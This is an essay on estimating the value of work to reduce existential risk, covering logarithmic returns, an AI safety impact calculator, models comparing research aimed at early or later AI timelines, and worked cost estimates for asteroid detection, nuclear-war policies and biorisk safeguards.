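The answer would be about $14 if a 50% chance of success required 1,000 times today's total instead of 100 times, and about $43 if it required only 10 times. A 100-fold error in the work required would therefore change the value by only a factor of about three, whereas an error in B changes the value by the same factor. Cotton-Barratt guessed that the modelling assumptions would usually add an error of no more than two or three times, and thought the result high enough to justify a more careful calculation with better-researched numbers.

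### A calculator for AI safety

It is harder to name a plausible range for the difficulty of making advanced AI safe. Daniel Dewey wanted a principled rough estimate of the chance that joining the AI safety research community would avert an existential catastrophe, and in 2015 Dewey and Cotton-Barratt released an interactive calculator for this. Users enter the total existential risk from highly capable AI (allowing for all the safety work people will do), the number of people who will be working on safety by the time such AI arrives, and the share of the bad scenarios that doubling this number would avert. They don't need to estimate x0 or y.

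Suppose the risk is 10%, the community will have 10,000 people, and doubling it would avert a tenth of the bad scenarios. (These inputs are invented.) The doubling lowers existential risk by 10% × 0.1, or 1 percentage point. Divided equally among the 10,000 extra people, that is 1 in a million each. With logarithmic returns, though, the first people to join do more than the last. The effect of one more person is:

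0.01 ÷ (10,000 × ln 2) = 1.4 in a million

This is already v, the reduction in total risk, and needs no further multiplying by p.

The calculator also avoids the common error of dividing the community's whole chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected to such a calculation because 500 people seem to have much more than half the chance that 1,000 people have. The size of the error depends on how far the field will get into the plausible range for the number of people needed. If the problem could take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 people and 1,000 will work on it, the average person's share of the chance of success is 4.6 times what one more person would add.

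Dewey and Cotton-Barratt expected the calculator's answers to be within a few orders of magnitude of the truth. They suggested a rough benchmark of 1 in 10 billion, and thought that anyone whose estimate was much lower could probably find something better to do. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future, so one person's share of that influence is roughly 1 in 10 billion. The estimate in the invented example is 14,000 times higher, but passing such a low benchmark doesn't show that AI safety is better than other work on existential risk.

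One early user complained that they had replaced one confusing quantity with two others, the total risk and the effect of a doubling. Dewey and Cotton-Barratt agreed that these inputs were tricky, but thought they were easier to approach than the final probability. Estimating the effect of a doubling still requires a guess about tractability, and any error in that guess directly affects the final probability.

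### The evidence from whole fields

So far, the case for logarithmic returns has depended on uncertainty about a single problem. The problem is solved once work on it reaches a fixed threshold, and returns look smooth only because nobody knows where that threshold is. In a field with many problems, the number actually solved could grow logarithmically with the work done, because people solve the easiest problems first.

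Cotton-Barratt considered a field with about as many problems costing $1 million to $10 million as costing $10 million to $100 million, where the expensive ones are no more valuable on average. In such a field, each tenfold increase in spending adds about the same benefit. This still holds if researchers pick problems by their ratio of benefit to cost, and roughly holds if they know nothing and work on every problem at once.

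Logarithmic returns fit less well when a field has few problems left to solve. In a simple simulation with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, researchers worked on all the unsolved problems in parallel. Under logarithmic returns, the marginal benefit should halve as total spending rises from 1,000 units to 2,000. It fell by a factor of only 1.4, because so few problems were left that each one got more attention. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

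Some historical evidence also supports logarithmic returns. If a field's resources grow exponentially and its returns are logarithmic, its output should grow linearly. Cotton-Barratt cited the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that the number of "first rate" scientific discoveries had grown this way. The number of new drugs approved in the United States had also risen roughly linearly while spending grew exponentially. In manufacturing, each doubling of production tends to cut costs by a fixed percentage, which fits logarithmic returns if producers learn in proportion to how much they make.

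Where a field has a record of its resources and progress, the estimate can be made directly from that record. Cotton-Barratt gave the example of medical research whose resources grow by 3% a year while healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. If the research causes that rise, each 3% increase in total resources adds 0.6 months, and a doubling adds about 14 months.

The drug figures are weaker evidence than they look, since they may have causes other than the easy discoveries running out. Returns may also diminish more slowly in young fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler measured progress by the number of first-rate contributors and found logarithmic returns in mature fields but returns closer to a square root in new ones. When a field grows 100 times larger, its marginal return becomes 10 times lower with square-root returns and 100 times lower with logarithmic returns. Applying the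 logarithmic rule to a young field would then underestimate the value of adding people as it grew. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well a count of contributors measures progress.

These records are also little help in estimating the chance of solving a problem that depends on one breakthrough. Cotton-Barratt doesn't apply the argument for fields to cases where one discovery is much larger than all the others, and recommends the single-threshold model for them instead. If safe AI requires one key idea, we can't tell from the history of drug approvals how hard that idea is to find.

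### Where logarithmic returns break down

Logarithmic returns are a starting point for someone who knows very little about a problem, but knowledge of how the task works can justify a different estimate. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, because $2 million couldn't pay for distributing doses to billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could make a real difference. A large, predictable cost like distribution sets a minimum for the total spending needed, and the chance of success may be concentrated just above that minimum.

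The cost of solving a problem can also have a ceiling. Suppose a slow, repetitive method is sure to work for $100 million, and researchers hope to find a quicker one. Returns may be roughly logarithmic while they look, but m rises sharply as spending approaches $100 million. In other cases the whole task is repetitive, such as paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish. Each dollar then removes about the same amount, however much people have already spent.

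Some work has to happen in sequence. If a safety method needs five experiments, each taking a year and building on the last, 1,000 extra people in the final year can't make up for a late start. The calculator uses only the eventual size of the community, so it ignores this, as its makers acknowledged. Models of timing partly account for it with a *relevance factor*, which measures how useful work is now compared with just before the deadline.

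Donny Feng argues that returns in most real situations follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Feng's example is solar energy. Global investment in renewables, most of it in solar, reached a record $386 billion in the first half of 2025, but solar still supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity. If solar is still on the steep part of its curve, extra money could do a lot of good even in a crowded field, but an estimate that divides by total spending would not show this.

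The objection that returns are S-shaped is a good one when researchers know roughly where a field is on its curve. They can observe how fast solar power is growing, but they have no such record for most one-off problems. Cotton-Barratt's model already gives a single problem an extreme S-shape, since spending has no return until it reaches D, where the return jumps, and further spending adds nothing. Averaging over all the places where the jump might be makes the expected returns logarithmic.

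The threshold is also a simplification, because research involves luck and some people work on ideas that can't succeed. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models both. A researcher must spend resources to think of each new approach, which is either valid or flawed. Flawed approaches never work, while valid ones succeed at a random time, typically sooner if the problem is easier. A run of failures could therefore mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

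The best strategy includes returning to old approaches. The researcher tries one approach for a while and then a new one. If the new one also fails, the researcher splits time between the two before thinking of another. The failure of the new approach suggests that the problem is hard, which makes the old approach's failure weaker evidence against that approach. If the researcher knew how hard the problem was, returning to an abandoned approach would never be worthwhile.

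Wu's model doesn't produce the 1/z pattern. In the version with very many small approaches, the best search for a problem of known difficulty is equally likely to succeed in every period, however many have already failed. If the problem might be easy or hard, the chance of success falls with repeated failure but levels off at the level for a hard problem.

Suppose each $100 million has a 10% chance of success if a problem is easy and a 1% chance if it is hard, and the two cases are equally likely. The first $100 million then has a 5.5% chance of success. After $1 billion has been spent without success, the chance for the next $100 million is 3.5%, and after $5 billion it is 1.1%. It then stays close to 1%, even after $50 billion. With the Pareto distribution, it would fall by another factor of ten between $5 billion and $50 billion.

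The difference comes from allowing only two possible speeds. Suppose instead that the success rate could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, with belief spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Averaging over these rates gives a marginal chance, as judged before the work begins, of almost exactly 1 ÷ (z × the logarithm of the ratio between the fastest and slowest rates), except near the ends of the range. Logarithmic returns therefore don't require a fixed threshold, but they do require uncertainty about the difficulty that spans many orders of magnitude. A researcher who is confident that a problem will take either a few years or a few decades should calculate m from those two cases.

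## Should work target risks that may come soon or later?

A year of AI safety research adds more to the chance of solving the problem if dangerous AI arrives in 10 years than if it arrives in 50, because people will have done less total work before it arrives. But an early arrival may be much less likely. Cotton-Barratt used v = p × m to weigh these two considerations.

The 2015 report compared safety work for two scenarios. In the early one, humanity first has to deal with roughly human-level AI by about 2035. In the later one, this happens between about 2035 and 2085. Cotton-Barratt divided the scenarios at about 2035 because the best strategies seemed to diverge there, and ignored anything after 2085 because work done in 2015 would probably matter less for it.

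The philosopher Toby Ord had argued that people facing a distant risk should first set a direction and build the field, and leave most of the detailed research for later. One way to build the field is to persuade students to consider a career in AI safety, but this could take decades to produce results. To prepare for AI that arrives soon, Cotton-Barratt favoured starting immediately on technical problems, such as how to give an AI the right values. Researchers might also have to guess what kind of AI will arrive and solve only that case, since they wouldn't have time for a more general solution.

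### Counting only the direct effect of the work

The first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work other people do later. It adds a relevance factor, n, which is how useful work done now is compared with work done just before the deadline. Researchers who are decades away from the technology don't know what it will look like, so some of their work will be useless. If half of it is useless, n is 0.5.

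The marginal chance of solving the problem is then proportional to n ÷ x, where x is the total work by the deadline, with each year's work also weighted by its relevance. Writing S for early ("soon") AI and L for later AI:

v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [x(L) ÷ x(S)]

The last ratio is inverted because an extra unit of work is less valuable when more total work is done. A fuller version also has a term for how difficult the two problems are. Cotton-Barratt left it out because it was unlikely to change the answer by more than a factor of about two.

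Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute estimated each ratio. The last row of the table is for the second model, and z is the work people had done by 2015.

| Ratio | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S) ÷ p(L) | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance, n(S) ÷ n(L) | 5 | 0.5 to 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, x(L) ÷ x(S) | 5 | 1.4 to 30 | 10 |
| Work already done, z(L) ÷ z(S) | 5 | 1 to 10 | 3 |

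With the medians, the first model gives:

v(S) ÷ v(L) = 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So an extra unit of work on early AI was worth about three times as much as one on later AI, even though early AI was less than a quarter as likely. Most of this difference comes from the factor of 10 for total work.

The estimates are few, all come from colleagues, and vary widely. Their product ranges from 0.12, using the lowest estimates, to 153, using the highest. No one person may have held either combination, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's numbers to another's could reverse the conclusion.

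### When work now leads to more work later

Present work clearly affects future work, contrary to the first model's assumption, because researchers train students and published results attract funding and attention. Cotton-Barratt therefore built a second model at the opposite extreme, in which a field grows exponentially and all its growth comes from the work already in it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that researchers have put 1,000 years of work into later AI and will have put in 100,000 by the time it arrives. If one more year of work now has no effect on anybody else, it raises the final total by 0.001%. In the second model, that year makes the field 0.1% bigger today and the field stays 0.1% bigger, so the final total rises by 0.1%, or 100 years of work.

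With logarithmic returns, a 0.1% increase in the total adds the same amount to the chance of success whether the deadline is in 2030 or 2080. A long wait therefore no longer dilutes the contribution. What matters is how much work people have already done, because an extra year makes a bigger proportional difference to a smaller field:

v(S) ÷ v(L) = [p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [z(L) ÷ z(S)] = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

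This reverses the result, and work on later AI comes out about 1.5 times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt chose the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The first favours work aimed at early AI because it ignores how present work builds the field. The second favours work aimed at later AI because it assumes that the field's growth never levels off and that none of it comes from outside events that would have drawn people in anyway.

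Since the models' estimates differ by a factor of only five, Cotton-Barratt concluded that work on the two scenarios had broadly similar value, with neither better by several orders of magnitude. Work on later AI seemed useful mainly for attracting more work, and people doing it should choose their projects with that in mind. The models also gave weak evidence that early AI deserved more attention than it was getting.

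The fear of looking silly was one reason to expect this neglect. If someone rightly gives early AI a 1% chance, 99 times out of 100 it won't come early, and the 1% will probably look much too high in hindsight. It is hard to ask anyone to spend 20 years on something that will probably look like a waste of time. People also often like problems that are close and concrete, which would push them towards early AI, but Cotton-Barratt tentatively thought the fear of looking silly was stronger.

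The last conclusion was that better estimates of the inputs would be valuable, because few people had studied them. The Global Priorities Project drew up a proposal to produce these estimates. It included estimating the relevance factor from past predictions of how future problems would be dealt with.

### How the probabilities have changed

A ratio of 0.22 means that if human-level AI arrives by 2085, there is about an 18% chance that it arrives by 2035. Few forecasters would now put the chance that low.

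Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has one of the shorter timelines for AGI. He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Full AGI, which would also cover exceptional achievements like new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later.

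In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed mainly about whether AI systems doing AI research could keep speeding up progress without much more computing power or data. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that this will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil expects a longer wait, giving that outcome about a 20% chance, with a median of 2040 for full automation. His 20% for the next few years is still higher than the 2015 median estimate of 18% for a less demanding milestone over two decades.

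Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast development, estimated in mid-2026 that progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Individual forecasts can also change quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

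If we update the old models with Legg's 50% as the chance of early AI and give the other 50% to later AI, the probability ratio rises from 0.22 to 1. The first model then favours early AI by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1. This treats minimal AGI as the same thing as roughly human-level AI and ignores the chance that it arrives between 2028 and 2035. It also keeps the 2015 medians for the other inputs, which are badly out of date because far more people now work on AI safety and less than nine years of the original 20 are left. The calculation shows how sensitive the models are to p, but its results shouldn't guide choices today.

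### Multiplying by the value of the future

People now mostly debate *timelines* (scenarios for when highly capable AI arrives) of a couple of decades or less. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares how much good a person's work would do if AI fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, by 2035 or by 2045. It leaves aside how likely each scenario is.

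The 2015 models leave out W, the value of averting a catastrophe, by treating it as the same for early and later AI. MacAskill and Taylor argue that it differs. An AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity, isn't the only thing that could ruin the future. If people prevent a takeover in 2027 and a handful of them then seize power using AI, preventing the takeover achieved much less than it could have. The note therefore uses:

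value of work against takeover = fall in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover

To compare timelines fully, we would multiply this by the probability of each one, which gives p × m × W.

Forethought estimates W as the chance of a near-best future, given that there is no takeover. This requires avoiding four kinds of failure, and each probability assumes success on the rows above it. Taylor's estimate comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second:

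| Given no AI takeover, the chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76% / 80% | 80% / 87% | 75% / 80% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 99% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 96% |
| Giving power to people with good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 20% | 55% / 14% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation | 50% / 35% | 55% / 42% | 40% / 40% |
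| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.14 / 0.043 |

(Taylor's four figures for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, but this doesn't change the order.)

MacAskill's and Taylor's estimates of how good the future is likely to be differ by a factor of three to five, mostly because MacAskill is much less confident that people with good enough values will hold power. Both still rate the 2035 scenario best, and the future is worth 29% more in it than in the 2027 scenario on Taylor's numbers and 54% more on MacAskill's. To do more good in the 2027 scenario, a person would have to reduce the chance of takeover by that much more than in the 2035 scenario.

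For example, suppose the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are equally likely, and a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by 3 in a million in the first and 2 in a million in the second. Without W, the researcher should work on 2027. The value of working on 2027 is still higher with Taylor's values, at 0.63 against 0.54, but narrowly lower with MacAskill's, at 0.132 against 0.136. An adjustment of this size matters only when the other factors are close, and p and m could easily differ between the scenarios by more than W does.

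The ability to reduce the risk also depends on when it comes. If it comes early, there is more risk to remove and fewer people are working on it. More time would let the community working on it grow. Forethought cites past growth of 10% to 25% a year in the effective altruism community, which would give it between two and six times as many resources in 2035 as in 2027. But under logarithmic returns, the community's effect depends on how much it adds relative to everyone's work. If its resources grew sixfold while the world's total work on AI safety grew tenfold, it would have less effect on the chance of success than before.

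MacAskill and Taylor therefore think that researchers and policy experts who already know the field and can start immediately should probably focus on short timelines, while funders should focus on timelines closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, before new organisations have formed and new researchers have trained. If progress is slower, funders may also have a long period in which they can pay for human-level AI systems to do safety research, which would be much easier to scale up than hiring people.

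How fast a funder should spend is a separate question from what to aim at. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* argues that funders should probably be spending more now, whereas earlier studies emphasised investing the money to spend more later.

For people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing an AI takeover, such as by making coups harder, Forethought tentatively recommends focusing on AI timelines of more than 10 years. Such work is useful only if there is no takeover, and Forethought argues that a takeover is less likely when society has had longer to prepare. Forethought is unsure of this, because current AI systems learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align with human values, and a later kind of AI might not be.

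### The assumption about China

The low value for 2045 depends heavily on Taylor's estimates for China. Taylor puts China's chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage (enough of a lead to dominate every rival) at 10% in the 2027 scenario, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045. If China becomes dominant, Taylor estimates about a 50% chance that fewer than 20 people end up controlling it. For a dominant United States, Taylor's estimate is 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045.

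If we give China the American figures instead, Taylor's chances of avoiding such extreme concentration of power become 79%, 92% and 94%, so later dates are better in this respect. The overall value is still highest in 2035, at 0.31, compared with 0.20 in 2045. But Taylor's lower figure for good values in 2045 also partly reflects the prospect of Chinese dominance. If the last two probabilities for 2045 were as high as those for 2035, the two dates would be about equal.

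The assumption can be challenged because it requires forecasting how two governments would behave decades from now with a technology that neither yet has. MacAskill also mentions a possible reason against the assumption, suggested by Taylor. If AI produces extremely persuasive false ideas, a state that controls information might protect its people from them better than an open society could.

MacAskill and Taylor initially expected the future to be most valuable on long timelines, but changed their minds, partly because of China. They say in the Forethought note that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put short timelines first. The ranking that W produces here is therefore fragile, though the case for including W is strong.

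### The case for giving short timelines more weight

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with MacAskill and Taylor and thinks most people should focus on short timelines. Trevor Levin sets out Greenblatt's reasons in *Timelines to what?*, an essay in the newsletter Multiplier. If AI arrives later, many more people will have worked on the problem, including world leaders. If it arrives soon, we probably already know which companies and countries will build it and roughly how, so we can target our work better. Greenblatt also thinks work aimed at short timelines usually stays useful if AI takes longer, and that the reverse is less often true.

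Levin turns these arguments into numbers. The essay asks when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, which may be some years before or after AI reaches any particular level of ability. Greenblatt endorsed a rough spread of this importance over time. Levin then multiplies each period by how much one person's work could affect the outcome, and rescales the results to add up to 100%:

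| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The essay applies this to someone choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's degree that takes all of 2027 and 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective from 2029 through 2036 and make no difference after that. With the unadjusted shares, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the adjusted shares, the job scores 87 and the degree scores 60.

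The answer depends on the multipliers, and the evidence for them is thin. Levin adapted them from the answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey from 2024, and says in Multiplier that they may be totally wrong. But the multiplier for the years before 2029 doesn't have to be as high as 3 for the case against the degree to hold. Anything above 1.2 is enough if the multipliers for the other periods stay the same.

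In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney surveys the arguments on both sides and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI has arrived. Greenblatt forecasts a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031, which puts the 30th percentile around 2029.

One disagreement in the survey comes from different views of how likely a catastrophe is overall. Someone who thinks it unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early AI, when nobody is ready, and so should work on those cases. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may see early AI as nearly hopeless, and do more good by preparing for later scenarios where success is possible. Both want to work on the timeline where m is highest, but they disagree about which one that is.

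Delaney also argues that it is easier to switch from short-timeline work to long-timeline work than the other way round, because if AI is slow to arrive there will be time to make a new plan. The exception is work that has to happen in sequence, such as building a community or negotiating some international agreements. Someone already working at a leading AI company should give more weight to very short timelines than a high-school student should, even if the two agree on every probability.

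These weightings alone don't determine which timeline the next person should work on, because that also depends on how much work already targets each one. Delaney suggests that someone measure this. Levin suspects that the AI safety field's current split isn't far from the adjusted shares. If so, even someone who accepts those shares has little reason to switch timelines.

### Projects that take years to pay off

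In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that the lasting disagreement between experts should leave most of us very unsure when AI will transform the world. His median is 2038, with an 80% chance that it happens between 3 and 100 years from now. Someone this uncertain shouldn't plan around a single year. Ord thinks that governments and academics do too little to prepare for early AI, but that people who already work on AI risk may focus on it too much and neglect slow projects.

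Writing a book, for example, takes about five years to have much effect. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Founding an organisation can be worth even more, because it can keep growing. In 2009, Ord and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined it.

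The 80% figure accounts only for the chance that the work comes too late. Ord acknowledges that AI safety work is also more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of being too late. Levin's shares show how large the difference could be. If importance is spread evenly within each period, a book begun in January 2027 that starts to have an effect in January 2032 would keep about 66% of its value on the unadjusted shares, but only 38% on the adjusted ones.

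Even a cut that large doesn't rule out the book, since a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses in the Forethought essay that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

Slow research may also keep some of its value if AI arrives early. Nesov's *Short Timelines don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that people could hand unfinished research programmes to AI systems, so they would only need to develop an idea far enough for an AI to continue the work. This would raise the relevance factor for long-term research if timelines are short, provided that the AI systems can be trusted to do safety research and that people have time to use the results.

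## What do the models say when real numbers are put in?

The 2015 comparison of early and later AI relied on a few colleagues' guesses. Some other risks allow better estimates. Astronomers can count asteroids, and researchers have surveyed experts on nuclear war and engineered epidemics. For AI, modellers mostly pick a range of values and calculate the results. All of these models also need an estimate of how much the work would help, which is usually less reliable than the estimate of the risk itself, even for asteroids.

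### Asteroids

*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) estimated the cost-effectiveness of a hypothetical programme to find and deflect dangerous asteroids. *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) looked instead at the search astronomers have carried out since the mid-1990s. For about $600 million, they had tracked over 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least 1 kilometre across, and very probably all those over 10 kilometres.

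Newberry's formula is:

cost per life saved = cost ÷ (P × D × A)

Here P is the chance of an impact in the next century, D is the expected number of deaths from it, and A is the chance that early warning would avert them.

P comes from the record of past impacts. An asteroid of 1 to 10 kilometres hits the Earth in about 1 century in 5,000, and a larger one in about 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry leaves out what the search itself found, because the aim is to judge whether it was worth buying in advance. (It found nothing on course to hit us, so in hindsight it saved nobody.)

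For the smaller asteroids, D is 1.9 billion deaths, from a 1992 NASA estimate that such an impact could kill a quarter of humanity. For the larger ones, Newberry assumes at least a 1% chance of extinction, and a future of 10^14 lives if humanity stays on Earth. A is 1 in 20 in both cases. The results are:

1–10 km: $600 million ÷ (1/5,000 × 1.9 billion × 1/20) = about $31,600 per life

Over 10 km: $600 million ÷ (1/1.5 million × 10^12 × 1/20) = $18,000 per life

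The second result counts future lives and depends almost entirely on how many there are. If humanity spreads through the solar system, Newberry's estimate becomes about 500 million lives per dollar.

We can avoid that dependence by calculating the price of a basis point. For the larger asteroids, p is 1 in 1.5 million. The search raises the chance of surviving such an impact by 1% × 1/20, so m is 0.0005. Multiplying p by m gives about 1 in 3 billion, so a basis point costs $180 trillion. Even if every such impact caused extinction, it would cost $1.8 trillion. Someone who counts only people alive today should therefore value the search for reducing the risk from smaller asteroids. The search costs $31,600 per life saved, which is several times more than malaria nets but far less than the $9 million or so that government programmes commonly accept.

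Newberry chose the 1 in 20 as a placeholder, partly because nobody has ever averted an impact and partly because a detailed discussion of deflection might help someone misuse it. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* uses Matheny's figure of 50% for a programme that costs $250 million a year and includes a test of deflection. The two estimates of how much the work helps therefore differ by a factor of ten, even though this is the risk we understand best. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, but an asteroid of 10 kilometres would be much harder to move.

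Newberry also estimates the value of finishing the search. The chance of an impact in the next century is now about 1 in 120,000 for the smaller asteroids and 1 in 150 million for the larger ones, and finishing might cost another $1.2 billion. Newberry gets $75,000 per life for the smaller asteroids and $1,800 for the larger ones. The $1,800 can't be right if the original search cost $18,000 per life, because the risk is now 100 times smaller and the work costs twice as much. The calculation leaves out the 1 in 20 chance that a warning helps, and apparently also the 1% chance that a large impact causes extinction. Including both raises the figure for the larger asteroids to $3.6 million per life. Including the chance that a warning helps raises the figure for the smaller ones to $1.5 million.

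### Asking experts about nuclear war

Nobody can estimate the chance of nuclear war by counting past ones, so Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert answered 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%.

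A second survey asked how six policies would change this risk. One would give the leaders of all nuclear-armed states a secure network for talking to each other in a crisis. Another would have each of those states carry out a "failsafe review" to look for ways its weapons could be launched by accident or on a false alarm.

Participants had to count only the effects a policy would cause. A new arms treaty might make a forecaster less worried simply because it shows that two countries are getting along, but those good relations aren't a benefit of the treaty, so they don't belong in m.

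Participants also estimated the chance that governments would adopt each policy, with and without $500 million for a non-profit campaigning for it. The medians were:

| Policy | Fall in risk if adopted: experts / superforecasters | Chance of adoption without → with $500 million: experts | Same: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% / 15% | 15% → 25% | 10% → 18% |
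| Failsafe reviews | 20% / 10% | 15% → 30% | 7% → 10% |
| Limits on risky AI in nuclear command systems | 20% / 7% | 20% → 30% | 9% → 12% |
| Treaty banning nuclear tests | 10% / 5% | 6.5% → 10% | 5% → 7% |
| End of the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% / 3% | 10% → 20% | 4% → 5% |
| Treaty ending production of bomb material | 9% / 3% | 5% → 6.5% | 5% → 9% |
| All six together | 50% / 42% | – | – |

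These answers are enough for a rough estimate of what the money buys. The median expert thought a crisis network would lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points. If $500 million makes adoption 10 percentage points more likely, then:

0.85 percentage points × 0.10 = 0.085 percentage points, or 8.5 basis points

That comes to about $59 million per basis point. The superforecasters' median estimates were a 0.1 percentage point fall in risk and an 8 point rise in the chance of adoption, which gives 0.8 basis points, or $625 million per basis point. The two groups' estimates of what the same grant achieves therefore differ by a factor of about ten, mostly because the superforecasters started from a lower risk and expected the network to remove a smaller share of it.

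Multiplying medians is crude. When Williams and colleagues calculated the ratio for each expert, the median was a 1.4-fold increase in the chance of adoption. Using that figure, the chance would rise from 15% to 21%, and the estimated cost would rise to about $98 million.

These basis points also measure the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people, and humanity could probably recover from most such catastrophes. If 1 in 100 of them were existential (a number invented for this example), reducing existential risk by one basis point would cost $5.9 billion on the experts' medians. If we count immediate deaths instead, reducing the risk of a catastrophe with 10 million victims by 8.5 basis points would save 8,500 lives on average, at about $59,000 each, or less if the war killed more people.

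The median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys, and each group also had to predict the experts' median forecast, as an early check on accuracy. Even so, a third of the participants gave at least one set of answers that couldn't all be true, such as a risk that goes up whether or not a given event happens. The researchers dropped these answers, which made up fewer than 5% of the forecasts.

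### Epidemics and the record of the forecasters

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3% a year, and 1.5% if large language models reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

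Participants also forecast the risk under various safeguards, and *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, an overview of the study, describes "promising avenues for mitigation". If safeguards returned the annual risk to the baseline, they would reduce it by 120 basis points, which is an upper limit on their benefit. An estimate of their cost would have to come from another source.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar multiple for attackers working alone, using historical cases as well as expert judgement. If AI made many more science graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza and plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. In the model, this increase adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Estimating the risk of an extinction-level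 pandemic also requires a guess about how often an outbreak would become that severe. This is partly why the estimated cost per life-year saved ranges from about 12 cents to $1,600 across the three models by Millett and Snyder-Beattie.

One reason to be cautious about these forecasts is that most participants in the 2025 study thought AI wouldn't surpass human experts on the virology test until after 2030, when it already had. Part of the condition attached to the 1.5% forecast was therefore true when they made it.

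This fits the wider record on AI. Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent progress more than AI experts did. Superforecasters also tend to give lower estimates of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts. The questions scored so far are about how fast AI improves, so they don't show whether the experts are also closer on extinction. A forecaster who underestimated that speed should raise p for the next decade or two, but may still be right about how likely people are to handle the problem.

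There is almost no data for scoring forecasts of the catastrophes themselves. In 2005, the median estimate in a survey of 79 security experts was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack happened, but that outcome had an 80% chance even if the estimate was right.

### What share of income should go to reducing AI risk?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from what people already pay to avoid dying. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death should be worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year.

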